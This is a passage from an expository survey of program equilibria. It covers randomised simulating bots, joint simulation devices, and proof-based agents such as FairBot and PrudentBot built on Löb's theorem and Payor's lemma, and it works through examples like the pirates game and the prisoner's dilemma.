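because otherwise it starts two simulations, and both must finish within *t* − 1 further levels. If *f*(*t* − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), the formula makes *f*(*t*) at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which is ε/(1 − ε) again. Since *f*(0) starts below this bound, no later value exceeds it. When ε is below 1/2 the bound is less than 1, so the program may never halt. Its chance of halting is at most 1/9 at ε = 0.1 and 1/99 at ε = 0.01.

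A larger ε would restore halting, but the bot would then rarely simulate its opponents. In a game with *n* players, each program starts an average of (*n* − 1)(1 − ε) simulations, and this average must not exceed 1 for the programs to halt. With eleven players, ε must be at least 0.9.

### Simulating one opponent at random

A bot that picks one opponent at random and simulates only that one avoids the explosion. This is enough in some games. Take a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player either gives 1 unit to everybody, including themselves, or keeps 2. Each bot copies the opponent it happened to simulate. If player 1 defects with probability *q*, the other two each defect with some probability *p*. Half of their simulations show player 1, and the other half show a fellow bot that defects with probability *p*, so

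*p* = ½(1 − ε)*q* + ½(1 − ε)*p*, which gives *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

By defecting, player 1 gains *q* and loses 2*p*, and so does not benefit as long as ε is at most 1/3. The players could also simulate each other in a ring. Both schemes work because a defection leads to punishment for everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first.

Player 1 does need to know this in the three-player game with two potential defectors. There, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everybody or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can only move 3 units from one of them to the other. Suppose player 2 always defects, player 1 simulates each opponent half the time, and ε is small enough to ignore. Player 3's bot simulates player 2 and defects in response, so player 2 loses 3 units. When player 1 simulates player 2, it sees the defection and moves 3 units from player 2 to player 3. When it simulates player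 3, it mistakes the retaliation for an unprovoked defection and moves 3 units from player 3 to player 2. These transfers cancel out on average, so player 2 gets 8 instead of the 6 it would get if both cooperated.

Player 1 cannot deter both opponents by simulating one more often than the other. Player 2 gains 5 units by defecting, and player 3's retaliation takes back at most 3, so player 1 has to take back the other 2 on average. This requires the probability of simulating player 2 to exceed that of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 requires the same margin in the other direction.

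### Programs that choose their own time step

Cooper and colleagues' solution is for each program to fix the depth of its simulations before it starts any. Every program receives a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and calls the count *T*. It then behaves as if it were in round *T* + 1 of a repeated game, and reconstructs the earlier rounds by running all the programs, its own included, on shortened copies of the sequence:

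```
T = how many numbers in r come before the first one below ε
for t = 1 to T:
    for each player j:
        a[t][j] = program j, run on r without its first T + 1 − t numbers
return π(a[1], ..., a[T])
```

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so *T* is 3. The program first runs every program on the sequence that starts at 0.04. The first number these copies read is below ε, so they act without running any simulations, and their actions form round 1. The program then runs every program on the sequence that starts at 0.81. These copies have a *T* of 1, so they respond to round 1, and their actions form round 2. The sequence that starts at 0.35 produces round 3 in the same way, and the program then chooses its real action in response to all three rounds.

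Each simulated copy has a smaller count than the program that called it, so no chain of calls is longer than *T*, and *T* is finite with probability 1. The players can use different values of ε, because the count for the smallest ε still falls with every call. A copy cannot determine from its sequence how many numbers are missing from the front, or therefore whether it is in a simulation.

The policy π now responds to the whole history, not just to one action of one opponent. It can implement grim trigger, or a strategy like win-stay, lose-switch that depends on the program's own last move. In the game with two potential defectors, player 1's program can punish whichever player defected first and ignore the retaliation that followed.

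The programs halt with probability 1, but they can take a long time to do so. With *n* players, a program with count *T* sets off (*n* + 1)*ᵀ* − 1 calls in all. Large counts are rare, but the number of calls grows so quickly with *T* that the expected running time is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2. Nearly all of these calls are repeats. With three players and a count of 9, which is the average at ε = 0.1, there are 262,143 calls but only 27 different ones, one for each player in each round. If the programs store each result and reuse it (memoization), the expected running time becomes finite. It then grows only as a power of 1/ε, provided the policies themselves are quick to compute.

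### Shared random numbers

Suppose first that all the programs read the same random sequence and use the same ε. Their counts are then equal, so their real actions all belong to the same round. Cooper and colleagues call these programs correlated ε-grounded bots, and prove that their expected payoffs match those of a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies to them. For any number of players, if a list of payoffs is feasible with correlation and gives every player strictly more than their minimax value, some equilibrium of correlated bots produces it when ε is small enough.

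This covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's theorem, which allows only independent randomising, but it excludes payoffs exactly equal to the minimax value. In the game where two players each fight or relinquish, independent randomising gave each player at most 3⅛. Correlated bots can instead take turns, with player 1 fighting in odd rounds and player 2 in even ones. Nobody can predict which round will be the real one, and at ε = 0.1 the players expect about 5.26 and 4.74. If a player fights out of turn, the opponent fights in every later round, so the player who deviated expects only 2. For the general proof, Cooper and colleagues use a lemma by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, which provides a fixed schedule of actions that gives exactly the target payoffs and never leaves a player expecting much less than the target.

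Each program also has private random numbers, since a punishment may be a mixed strategy. A simulation cannot predict what these numbers will be in the real game, so the bots replace any action that involved them with a mark and treat an unscheduled mark as a deviation. The mark appears whenever a program reads its private numbers, even if they don't affect its action, because no general method can determine whether they do.

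The players can create a shared sequence themselves, much as they did in Kalai and colleagues' joint lottery. Each writes a random string of bits into the program, and the programs combine the strings and use the result to generate further numbers. A player cannot bias the combination if somebody else's string is uniformly random. But a finite string generates only finitely many different sequences, so there must be a last possible time step, and a program that knew it had reached this step could defect safely. Cooper and colleagues expect this to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, but leave the question for later work. (DiGiovanni and Clifton had earlier used a shared signal to make programs stop at the same depth, in a model where the programs disclose private information.)

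### A device that simulates everyone together

A separate device can also hold the shared sequence and run the simulations for everybody. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a device that simulates the players' whole interaction, shows all of them the result, and then lets them act. If the simulated players have no device of their own, the real players still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because having just watched a simulation, they know that they are in the real game.

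If the simulated players do have the device, they watch simulations too. To keep this from going on forever, the device runs each requested simulation only with some fixed probability *p*, say 99%, and otherwise the players have to act immediately. The deepest simulation corresponds to round 1 of a repeated game, and the real interaction corresponds to the last round. The real interaction comes after exactly *k* nested simulations with probability *pᵏ*(1 − *p*), which is also the weight of round *k* + 1 in an infinitely repeated game with discount factor *p*. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the two games are strategically equivalent for any number of players, so the same folk theorem holds for the game with the device.

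A player about to act knows how many simulations are below it, but not how many are above. The probability of being *n* levels deep is *pⁿ*(1 − *p*), regardless of how many simulations the player has watched. With a refusal rate of 1%, *p* is 0.99, so each player has a 99% chance of being simulated. Defecting benefits a player only in the real game, and in a simulation it provokes punishment at higher levels. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to one's own location. Kovarik and colleagues show that two of the three standard methods give the probabilities above, and that the third gives odd answers even in ordinary repeated games.

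The players don't have to show each other their code, but somebody has to run the device. In one example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does, and both authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. They give her programs that read a list of earlier simulated donations and output a number, and she runs the recursion on her own computer. These programs can't detect whether they are in a simulation. Programs that logged in to their owners' bank accounts would be much harder to fool, since Cecile would have to build a convincing replica of the bank.

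Players can also learn that they are real if the device limits the number of nested simulations. With a limit of three, players who have watched three simulations know that they are real. In the prisoner's dilemma they defect, and cooperation then unravels by backward induction, as it does when the game is repeated a known number of times.

Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated bots as very roughly a version of this device without the central operator. Both constructions can sustain bad outcomes as well as good ones. Kovarik and colleagues still expect the device to help in practice, because it requires everyone's consent and nobody has a reason to consent to an outcome worse than they would otherwise get.

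### Three pirates and their lawyers

Uncorrelated ε-grounded bots run the same algorithm with independent random sequences, one for each program. They still halt, but their real actions usually belong to different rounds. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide.

Each of the three pirates can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect and the others cooperate, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each, or a lone defector gets 14, and everyone else gets nothing. If two or more pirates hire lawyers, the lawyers enforce an equal split and all three pirates get 9 after fees. A single lawyer cannot stop a defector. If only one pirate hires a lawyer and nobody defects, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

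With shared random numbers, the pirates can sustain full cooperation by hiring lawyers after any defection. A pirate who defects gains at most 4 if the first defection happens in the real round, and loses at least 1 if it happens in an earlier, simulated round. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, so the threat works when ε is at most 1/5. The threat depends on the other two pirates hiring their lawyers together, which they do because they have seen the same history.

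Without shared numbers, pirate 1 can exploit the lack of coordination between pirates 2 and 3. Pirate 1's program reads the number just after the one that ended its count, and defects if that number is below *q*. Pirate 2's bot simulates this program on shortened copies of pirate 2's own sequence. The copies all end the same way, so the program reads the same number every time. Pirate 2 therefore sees defection either in every simulated round, with probability at most *q*, or in none. The same holds for pirate 3. Because the three sequences are independent, the two observations and pirate 1's real action are independent too.

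Suppose pirates 2 and 3 notice as often as they can, with probability *q* each. If they respond with lawyers, both hire one with probability *q*², and pirate 1 expects

9*q*² + (1 − *q*²)(10 + 4*q*).

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets 14 from every real defection. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if neither of the others defects and nothing if either does, so the expected total is

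14*q* + 10(1 − *q*)³.

| Probability that pirate 1 defects | Pirate 1's payoff if the others respond with lawyers | Pirate 1's payoff if the others respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10.88 | 7.72 |
| 1/2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 3/4 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Defecting in response deters a pirate who defects occasionally, and hiring lawyers deters one who always defects, but neither deters one who defects three quarters of the time. Cooper and colleagues check that mixing the two responses works no better than using the better one alone, so pirate 1 gets at least 10 21/32 by defecting three quarters of the time, more than the 10 from cooperating. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium of uncorrelated bots. The loss in this game is modest, because the pirates can all hire lawyers and get 9 each, which is an equilibrium even without programs.

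### What private random numbers can support

The pirate example leads to a general test. One player deviates with probability *q*, and each of the others independently notices with probability *q* and responds to the action they saw. If the others have responses that make every such deviation unprofitable by some small margin, Cooper and colleagues construct uncorrelated bots that sustain the target payoffs. If some deviation is profitable however the others respond, no uncorrelated bots can sustain those payoffs. The test leaves only borderline cases undecided.

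Many games pass. In some, payoffs add up as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, with a separate amount for each player's action. For these additively separable games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness: the bots can sustain any payoffs that are feasible without correlation and strictly above the minimax values. The game with two potential defectors is of this kind. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, players 1 and 3 each notice with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and each takes 3 units from player 2 in response. The change in player 2's payoff is at most

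5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε),

so cooperation holds when ε is at most 1/6.

Uncorrelated bots also help with just two players, because they can enforce some mixed strategies that a bot with a single simulated action cannot. In one trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. A charitable player 2 keeps $2 and returns $4, and a greedy one keeps $4 and returns $2. Suppose player 2's program is charitable in odd rounds and greedy in even ones. Player 1's program sends the money unless the last round it saw was an odd one where player 2 was greedy. At ε = 0.1, player 1 expects about $3.05 and player 2 about $2.95, while an always-greedy player 2 would expect only about $2.11. Without the round number, player 1's program could not distinguish scheduled greed from cheating.

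A second trust game defeats uncorrelated bots, although a simpler pair of programs solves it. The only change is that a greedy player 2 now keeps all $6, while a fair one still returns $4 and keeps $2. Suppose player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, and player 1 notices with probability *q* and keeps the money. Player 2 then expects

(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) = 2 + 2*q* − 4*q*²,

which is more than 2 whenever *q* is between 0 and 1/2. Being greedy a quarter of the time brings in $2.25.

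The simpler solution is for player 2 to submit a program that is always fair and never simulates anyone. Player 1's program runs it twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if it was fair both times. If player 2 is greedy with probability *q*, player 1 now sends the money with probability (1 − *q*)², and player 2 expects

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than 2. Player 1 already gets $4, the most that player 1 can get in this game, so neither player can gain by switching. The second run makes the difference, and it is safe because player 2's program starts no simulations of its own.

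### A limit for all simulating programs

Cooper and colleagues prove that no cleverer way of simulating can solve the pirates' problem, even though the simpler pair succeeded where the bots failed. They call a program simulationist if it uses other programs only by running them, and if any program it supplies to them as an opponent is also simulationist. Without the second condition, a program could learn about its opponent's wording indirectly, by running it against a third program that compares texts. The theorem also assumes that no program punishes an opponent by never halting.

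The proof assigns a time step to every simulationist program, even one written without any notion of time steps. For a given random sequence, the time step is the depth of the longest chain of nested simulations that the program would start. A deviating player can submit a program that computes its own depth, behaves normally if the depth is below some threshold *t*, and deviates otherwise. An opponent whose depth is *t* or less simulates only copies with depths below *t*, which all behave normally, so only an opponent whose depth is at least *t* + 1 can detect the deviation.

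In the pirate game, each pirate would have to look deeper than the other:

1. Let *t* be the largest depth that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4, and let pirate 1 defect whenever it reaches that depth.
2. Defecting in response can't deter this, because pirate 1 would still expect at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. The others must respond with lawyers.
3. Write *d* for the probability that pirate 1 defects and *s* for the probability that pirate 2 notices. Even if pirate 3 always notices, deterrence requires 4*d*(1 − *s*) ≤ *s*. Since *d* is at least 3/4, *s* must be at least 3/4 as well, so pirate 2's program must reach depth *t* + 1 with that probability.
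4. Now let pirate 2 defect at depth *t* + 1 or more. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4.
5. But *t* was the largest depth that it reaches so often, which is a contradiction.

Tennenholtz's programs sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness, because comparing their texts always exposes every deviator. Simulation avoids the fragility of text comparison, but without shared randomness it can't support every outcome that text comparison can.

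### Equilibria that remain uncharacterised

Nobody has determined exactly which outcomes simulationist programs can sustain with private random numbers alone. The theorem gives a condition that every such equilibrium must satisfy, but Cooper and colleagues do not know whether these programs can sustain every outcome that satisfies it.

The best programs may need unusual distributions of depth. In an example with a government and 99 citizens, the government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and the citizens pay or evade taxes. The citizens can deter a dictatorship only if all 99 evade, so each must be very likely to notice it. The government must also be able to notice a citizen who evades only at very great depths. The ε-grounded bots stop with the same probability at every level, and Cooper and colleagues show that no programs with such depths can meet both requirements in a democracy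 where everyone pays. The theorem does not rule out other distributions, such as one where the government's program acts without simulating four times in five and each citizen's program almost always simulates exactly one level down.

Cooper and colleagues also sketch a program that simulates each opponent several times at shallow depths and once at greater depths, and checks whether an apparent deviation was a punishment. They conjecture which equilibria the program could sustain, but do not prove the conjecture. For two players, they show that the theorem does not rule out any outcome that gives both players strictly more than their minimax values and is efficient in a slightly stronger sense than usual. It is also not known whether programs can reach all of these outcomes.

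Other recent work studies simulation without programs that commit to a response. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, let one player simulate another whose random draws the simulation cannot predict. Simulation then no longer benefits both players in every trust game, and it never helps if the simulated player's action can depend on the simulator's. It can still help if the simulator can choose how much to trust, or if the game involves coordination as well as trust. Deciding whether simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players is NP-hard in general. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses games with simulation as one of its benchmarks for algorithms that choose strategies for players with imperfect memory.

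## Programs that prove things about each other in general games

FairBot looks for a proof about its opponent instead of running the opponent's code, so two FairBots cannot start an endless chain of calls. They cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The same theorem lets programs aim at a target profile in any finite game, but it helps less when the best outcome is a lottery or when the players have several targets to choose from.

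### Löb's theorem

The programs of Barasz and colleagues search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs, and about its own proofs, by encoding them as numbers. Write □φ for the statement that PA proves φ, and ⊢ φ if PA really does prove φ. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove φ. PA can therefore prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ itself, even though □φ → φ means only that φ is true if PA proves it. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so the theorem implies Gödel's result that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

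Suppose two FairBots have different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. Together these give ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
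4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

Each search therefore succeeds, and both programs cooperate. The argument leads to cooperation because a FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof. If each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same four lines would lead to mutual defection.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about sentences that assert their own provability. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* points out that "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is such a sentence.

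### Calculating what two programs do

There is a way to find the result without searching for any proofs. Number the steps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step count □φ as true if φ was true at every earlier step. Step 0 has no earlier steps, so every □φ is true there. As the steps go on, each □φ can change only once, from true to false, so the programs eventually settle on an action, which is the one they really play. Barasz and colleagues used a computer program to check their results by this kind of calculation. Here C is cooperation, D is defection, and DefectBot is a program that always defects:

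| Programs | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |

The method works for all modal agents, which are programs whose actions depend only on what PA can prove about the other players' behaviour. A modal agent of rank 0, such as FairBot, considers only how its opponent acts towards it. An agent of higher rank can also test how the opponent would act towards modal agents of lower rank than itself. Because modal agents respond only to behaviour, rewording a program doesn't change how they treat it. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it compares programs' texts.

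Barasz and colleagues introduce PrudentBot, an agent of rank 1, to correct what they see as a fault in FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the extra payoff from defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. No agent of rank 0 can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

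PrudentBot searches for its second proof in a stronger system, PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent. In the step method, a search in PA+1 skips step 0, which is necessary because FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at step 0 and defects only afterwards. Proving that FairBot defects requires the assumption that PA doesn't prove the false statement that DefectBot cooperates.

### Aiming at any target profile

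In a general game, each player can submit a program of this form:

```
if PA proves that every other player plays its part:
    play this player's part of the target profile
otherwise:
    play the fallback action
```

Let E be the statement that all the players play their parts. A proof of E includes a proof that everyone else plays their part, so it would lead each program to play its own. Hence ⊢ □E → E, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ E. The argument works for any number of players, whether or not they have the same actions.

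More actions make the programs more complicated. With two actions, one formula is enough, since the program can take the first action if the formula is true and the second if it is false. With *m* actions, a modal agent needs *m* formulas, and exactly one of them must be true whatever the other players do. The simplest way to ensure this is to put the proof searches in order. A program with three actions might take the first if it can prove *p*, the second if it cannot prove *p* but can prove *q*, and the third if it can prove neither. Like Tennenholtz's program, it also needs information about which player it is acting for.

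Additional players make punishment harder, because the programs must find out who deviated. Recall the three-player game in which players 2 and 3 can each defect, and player 1 can only move 3 units from one of them to the other. Suppose player 2 submits DefectBot. Player 3's program then defects as punishment, so neither of them is playing its part. Player 1's program can tell them apart with a second search. For each player *j*, it looks for a proof of

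□E → (player *j* plays its part).

It finds this proof for player 3, whose program plays its part whenever E is provable. It cannot find one for player 2. If it could, PA would prove □E → E and therefore, by Löb's theorem, E itself, but E is false. Player 1 therefore takes the units from player 2, who ends with 5 instead of 6.

With the same reasoning, programs can identify a single deviator in any finite game. They can also solve the pirates' problem, which simulation with private random numbers could not solve. If pirate 1 submits a program that defects, the programs of pirates 2 and 3 both fail to find the proof, so both hire lawyers and pirate 1 gets 9 instead of 10. Neither program draws a random depth, so one cannot detect a deviation that the other misses.

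### Bounded searches and Payor's lemma

FairBots that limit the length of their proofs rely on a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch (2016) proved. A bounded search always ends, so another program can check whether it failed. *Yet More Modal Combat* notes that a much longer search can go through all the short proofs and confirm that a shorter search found nothing. The longer search can therefore replace PA+1. It takes a lot of computing time, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Barasz and colleagues accept that even the bounded versions of their programs might be too slow to use.

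Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, leads to cooperation without Löb's theorem. It states that if ⊢ □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then ⊢ *x*. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains the lemma by calling a group trustworthy if □*x* → *x*, meaning that it cooperates if it provably cooperates. Suppose that each member cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. The proof that they all cooperate is short:

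1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, so a proof of *x* yields a proof that the group is trustworthy.
2. By the members' rule, a proof that the group is trustworthy leads to *x*. Therefore ⊢ □*x* → *x*.
3. The group is thus provably trustworthy, so by the members' rule, ⊢ *x*.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies Payor's Lemma to a group of three and estimates that the proofs are about three times as efficient as those that use Löb's theorem. The lemma may also work in more settings than Löb's theorem. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma's proof needs only two basic rules about provability, while Löb's theorem fails in theories that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A probabilistic version of the lemma would let programs cooperate when they are merely confident in each other, but the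 reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes such a version as a possibility.

### Taking turns at being exploited

In some games, the best outcome is a lottery. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each player 1, mutual cooperation gives each 2, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 10 and leaves the other with 0. Two PrudentBots are an equilibrium and get 2 each, but this is no longer efficient. If each player independently cooperates with probability *p*, each expects

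2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 8*p* − 7*p*²,

which reaches a maximum of 3 2/7 at *p* = 4/7. If a fair coin decided which of them exploits the other, each would expect 5.

Modal agents can toss such a coin without a shared random signal, even though each agent is deterministic. Player 1 secretly chooses between two agents, X₁ and X₂, and player 2 between Y₁ and Y₂. In the step method, X₁ cooperates at step 0 and X₂ defects, which serves as a signal. Y₁ copies the signal from step 1 onwards, and Y₂ does the opposite. X₁ and X₂ then do the opposite of whatever player 2's agent has settled on. One of the two players therefore always exploits the other:

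| | Player 2 submits Y₁ | Player 2 submits Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits X₁** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 submits X₂** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

If both players choose with equal probability, each expects 5. As formulas about what PA can prove, the four rules are:

- X₁ cooperates if and only if □(¬□⊥ → the opponent defects).
- X₂ cooperates if and only if ¬□(¬□⊥ → the opponent cooperates).
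- Y₁ cooperates if and only if □(□⊥ → the opponent cooperates).
- Y₂ cooperates if and only if □(□⊥ → the opponent defects).

Here ⊥ is a contradiction, so □⊥ is true at step 0 and false at every later step. The formulas for Y₁ and Y₂ therefore check only step 0, and the formulas for X₁ and X₂ check only the later steps.

In every finite game, signals of this kind let players who choose their modal agents independently produce any joint probability distribution over combinations of actions, provided that at least one of them, say player 1, has two actions to signal with. Player 1 draws a combination from the distribution and submits an agent that encodes the other players' actions as a binary number in its first few steps, before settling on its own action. The other agents read the number and play the actions it assigns to them. With three other players who have four actions each, there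 are 64 possible messages, so six steps are enough.

This result concerns only which distributions the players can produce, and a player may still gain by submitting a different program. In the modified dilemma, both X₁ and X₂ cooperate with DefectBot, because they do the opposite of what it does. Player 2 can therefore submit DefectBot and get 10 every time.

To prevent this, an agent should let itself be exploited only by an opponent that would have let itself be exploited if the coin had fallen the other way. The agents can check this if each comes in infinitely many levels. At level *n*, X₁ cooperates only if it can also prove that X₂ would exploit this opponent at every level below *n*. The other three agents have matching conditions. Each player tosses a fair coin to choose between the two kinds of agent, and picks level *n* with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ, for *n* = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

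Each player still expects 5, and now neither can do better. Suppose player 1 submits a new program that exploits some of the Y₂ agents, the highest of them at level *n*. That agent cooperates only with programs that Y₁ exploits at every level below *n*. The new program therefore gets nothing from those Y₁ agents. It gets at most 10 from each Y₂ agent up to level *n*, and at most 2 from any agent that it does not exploit. Its expected payoff is at most

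5 − 2.6 × 0.9ⁿ,

which approaches 5 as *n* increases but never exceeds it. A program that exploits agents of both kinds can do so only at a single level, and expects at most 2.8. The same argument applies to player 2.

### Why the levels cannot end

In this game, a player can expect more than 2 in equilibrium only by choosing at random from agents whose ranks have no upper limit. Suppose instead that player 1 expects more than 2 and that player 1's agents have a highest rank. Let X be an agent of that rank. X's expected payoff must also exceed 2, so X exploits some agent Y that player 2 sometimes submits. Player 2 would do better with an agent that defects against X and otherwise behaves like Y. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. The new agent can therefore recognise X with as small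 a chance of error as player 2 likes.

None of player 1's other agents would detect the change, because they test opponents only against agents of lower rank than their own, and X has the highest rank. X is like the last round of a repeated game of known length, in which a player can defect without being punished later.

The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem because comparing two descriptions of the lottery shows whether both players have accepted it. Modal agents cannot compare texts. To find out whether an opponent would accept losing, X₁ has to test the opponent against an agent like X₂, so X₁ must have a higher rank than that agent. That agent then cannot test opponents against X₁. Doing so requires another agent of still higher rank, and the sequence never ends.

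An exact equilibrium requires unlimited rank, but a finite number of levels gives an approximate equilibrium that is good enough in practice. The same calculation shows that a player who switches to another modal agent gains at most the probability that the opponent chooses the highest level. With 100 equally likely levels, that gain is at most 0.01, compared with an expected payoff of 5.

### Agents that randomise

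Another problem with modal agents that can only output definite actions is that they have no equilibrium in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They do have one if each agent can output a mixed strategy and prove inequalities about the probabilities in the other agents' mixed strategies. To keep these inequalities decidable, the probabilities and payoffs must be algebraic numbers, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients.

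Every finite game with algebraic payoffs then has an equilibrium in modal agents, because the players can submit agents that ignore each other and play a Nash equilibrium of the base game. They can often do better by choosing a target that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Each agent plays its part of the target if it can prove that the others play theirs, and otherwise plays its part of the equilibrium. If one agent deviates, the others all fall back to the equilibrium, so they don't have to identify the deviator. In the modified dilemma, the target can be for each player to cooperate with probability 4/7, with mutual defection as the fallback. Each player's expected payoff is then 3 2/7, and a player who deviates gets at most 1.

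This method always leads to an equilibrium that the players cannot improve on for everyone without randomising over agents. In the modified dilemma, they can improve on it by randomising in this way, which gives them 5 each. An outcome there is efficient only if one player always exploits the other, so that the payoffs add up to 10. An agent that randomised between its two actions would sometimes produce mutual cooperation or mutual defection instead. The agents in an efficient equilibrium must therefore output definite actions, so they still need unlimited rank.

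Two questions seem to remain open. The first is whether every game has an efficient equilibrium in modal agents that can output mixed strategies. This is plausible, but the modified dilemma shows that such an equilibrium may require infinitely many agents of increasing complexity. The second is whether, when ranks are limited, players who randomise over agents can ever reach equilibrium payoffs that they could not reach by each choosing a single agent.

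These results leave it unclear how well proof-based cooperation generalises. The method produces equilibria in every game, and many of them are better for everyone than those of the base game. But the ordinary prisoner's dilemma needs only two short programs, while a dilemma with different payoffs needs an infinite family designed for that game. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* describes results about modal agents as "of very limited scope", partly because the programs are made for specific games rather than derived from general rules of reasoning. The programs that aim at a target profile are open to the same criticism, since somebody has to choose the profile first.

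### The order of the search

A program need not have only one target. It can look for a proof of one outcome and try another if it fails, in which case the order of the searches can decide what happens. Take the meeting game again, where a meeting is worth 2 to the player whose favourite place it is and 1 to the other. Player 1 prefers the first place and player 2 the second. Let each also have the option of staying at home, which gives both of them nothing. Player 1 submits this program:

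```
if PA proves that the other player goes to the first place:
    go to the first place
otherwise, if PA proves that the other player goes to the second place:
    go to the second place
otherwise:
    stay at home
```

If player 2 submits the same program, Löb's theorem applies to the first search, and the players meet at the first place. If both programs search in the opposite order, the players meet at the second place. The game's payoffs and the acceptable outcomes are the same in both cases, but reversing the order moves one unit of payoff from player 1 to player 2.

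Now suppose that each program searches for its owner's favourite place first. The step method gives:

| Step | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | first place | second place |
| 1 | second place | first place |
| 2 and later | home | home |

Both players stay at home, although each program would have accepted either meeting place.

Even a single disagreement can cause this. Suppose player 1 keeps the program above, while player 2 submits one that goes to the second place if it can prove that player 1 does, and otherwise stays at home. Both players accept the second place, but they still don't meet. Player 2's program would have to prove that player 1's first search fails, which requires assuming that PA is consistent.

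The players do meet at the second place if both programs use PA+1 to search for proofs about it. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes the general method, which is to strengthen the proof system after every failed search so that later searches can prove that the earlier ones failed. This works only if the programs use the same system for the same outcome. If each used PA for its owner's favourite place and PA+1 for the other, both players would stay at home again.

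The stronger search also gives player 2 a reason to be stubborn. If both programs accept either place and search for the first place first, player 2 gets 1. Player 2 can get 2 instead by submitting a program that refuses the first place, so two flexible programs are not an equilibrium. Player 1 can prevent this by submitting a program that accepts only the first place, and player 2 then does best to accept it too. But if each player's program refuses the place that player likes less, both players get nothing. Barasz and colleagues expected this difficulty in general. The counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but don't show how to resolve it.

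## When separately written programs meet

The equilibria described so far consist of programs that somebody designed to go together. Programmers who work separately may write different texts even if they use the same method and aim at the same outcome. For example, one may write a FairBot in C++ and the other in Python. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* reserves the word "robust" for equilibria that do not depend on testing whether two programs are identical. FairBots and ε-grounded bots are robust in this sense, but CliqueBot is not. A stronger kind of robustness requires cooperation between programs built by different methods, such as one that searches for proofs and one that simulates. Neither kind helps two people who each insist on their own favourite meeting place, because they disagree about the outcome itself, which better ways of reading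 code would not change.

### Provers and simulators in the prisoner's dilemma

Oesterheld's 2022 note examines what happens when different cooperative programs meet in the prisoner's dilemma. The programs are FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded bot and CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation"), which comes from Critch, Dennis and Russell's *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. FairBot has to prove the stronger claim that the opponent cooperates.

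All four programs cooperate with each other, subject to a condition on PrudentBot. If ε is at most 2/3, no opponent can get more than the mutual cooperation payoff against any of them, so every pair is a program equilibrium.

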